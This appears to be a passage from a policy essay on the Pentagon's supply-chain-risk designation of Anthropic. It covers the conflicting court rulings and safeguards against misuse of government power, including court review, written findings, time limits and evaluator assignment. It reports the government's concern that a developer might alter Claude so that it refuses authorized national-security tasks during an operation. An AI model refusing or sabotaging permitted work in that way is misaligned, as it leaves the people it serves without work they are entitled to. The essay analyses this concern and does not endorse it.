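The Pentagon then formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two procurement statutes, which let the government exclude a vendor from contracts and limit its role in other contractors' supply chains. When Lawfare examined the designation, before the courts had ruled, it knew of only one earlier public use of these powers. In Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026), Anthropic's lawyer argued that the government usually reserves the label for companies from countries it considers adversaries. He also argued that the Pentagon had to try less intrusive measures, and could simply have declined to buy the model.

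The government's argument resembles the case for entity-based regulation. Anthropic had strong views about how the military should use Claude. If it altered the model to refuse certain tasks, the military might find out during an operation. Testing the current version could not rule this out, because the risk comes from what the company might do later. Lawfare thought the designation went beyond what the statute allows, but agreed that concerns about Anthropic's reliability as a vendor were real.

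Two courts reached opposite conclusions about the separate designations. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism. She wrote that the government had no articulable basis for thinking the company would sabotage its model, and that its actions came from a desire "to make a public example out of Anthropic" (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other statute by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to stop it from performing authorized national-security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). In October, Anthropic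 asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

The courts applied different laws, but they also disagreed about whether the Pentagon had good reason to fear sabotage, so the episode is not a settled case of abuse. It does show that a contract dispute can quickly turn into a sanction against a whole company. OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, so such a sanction can also shift business to a competitor, whether or not officials intend it.

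The designation used procurement law, and a safety regulator would have different powers. The restrictions on two Anthropic models in June 2026 also show that governments can misuse power over individual models. But an order against one model leaves the company free to sell its other models. The designation covered the company's products in general, including ones it had not yet built.

### Courts, written findings and time limits

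Court review helped Anthropic before any final ruling. By March 26 the California court had temporarily blocked one of the designations, according to Anthropic's (2026) appeal brief in the other case. The government also retreated from Hegseth's post when its lawyers told the California court that contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. But the final rulings took six months or more, and a smaller company might not have survived the uncertainty.

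How well a court can guard against misuse depends on how closely it examines the government's reasons. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, only the federal courts in Washington could review an emergency order. A judge could overturn a final order only if it was arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful, and any appeal would go to the court that ruled against Anthropic in September. The arbitrary-or-capricious standard lets a regulator act on uncertain evidence, as it will often have to, but it also makes it harder to catch an official who gives a plausible reason but acts for another.

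Anthropic's draft protects much better against misuse by government, because a court would decide without deferring to Commerce. Hashim sees the draft as the work of a company protecting itself after a capricious administration targeted it. That seems right, and it also explains why the draft is so weak against capture. A legislature could protect against both by letting officials inspect developers and demand reports with little court involvement, while requiring closer court review of orders that restrict a whole company.

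When officials must put their findings in writing, a judge can compare their stated reason with the evidence and with their public statements. Written findings are most useful when they come before the decision. Anthropic's brief refers to a Pentagon determination dated March 3, four days after Hegseth's post, that did not reach the company until March 19. The FRONTIER Act would do better, because an emergency order would take effect only when the developer received it and would have to describe the conduct that creates the danger. At a hearing, the developer would also get all the information the Secretary relied on. However, officials could still use procurement law against a developer for reasons other than catastrophic risk, as the Pentagon did.

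Time limits prevent a sanction from lasting just because nobody gets around to lifting it, but they do less against officials who are determined to keep it. If the bill's limits of 45 and then 90 days had applied to the designation of March 3, it would have expired in mid-July unless officials made a new finding. They probably would have done so, because the Pentagon reconsidered one designation in early June and reaffirmed it (Miller, 2026, *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*).

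Congress could also withhold the power to punish a developer from any department negotiating a contract with that developer. The Pentagon was both Anthropic's customer and the judge of whether the company was trustworthy. The Commerce Department would have less of a conflict, but its Secretary answers to the same president. Assigning evaluators at random would also help, since an administration that chose them case by case could send friendly evaluators to companies it liked and hostile ones to companies it didn't.
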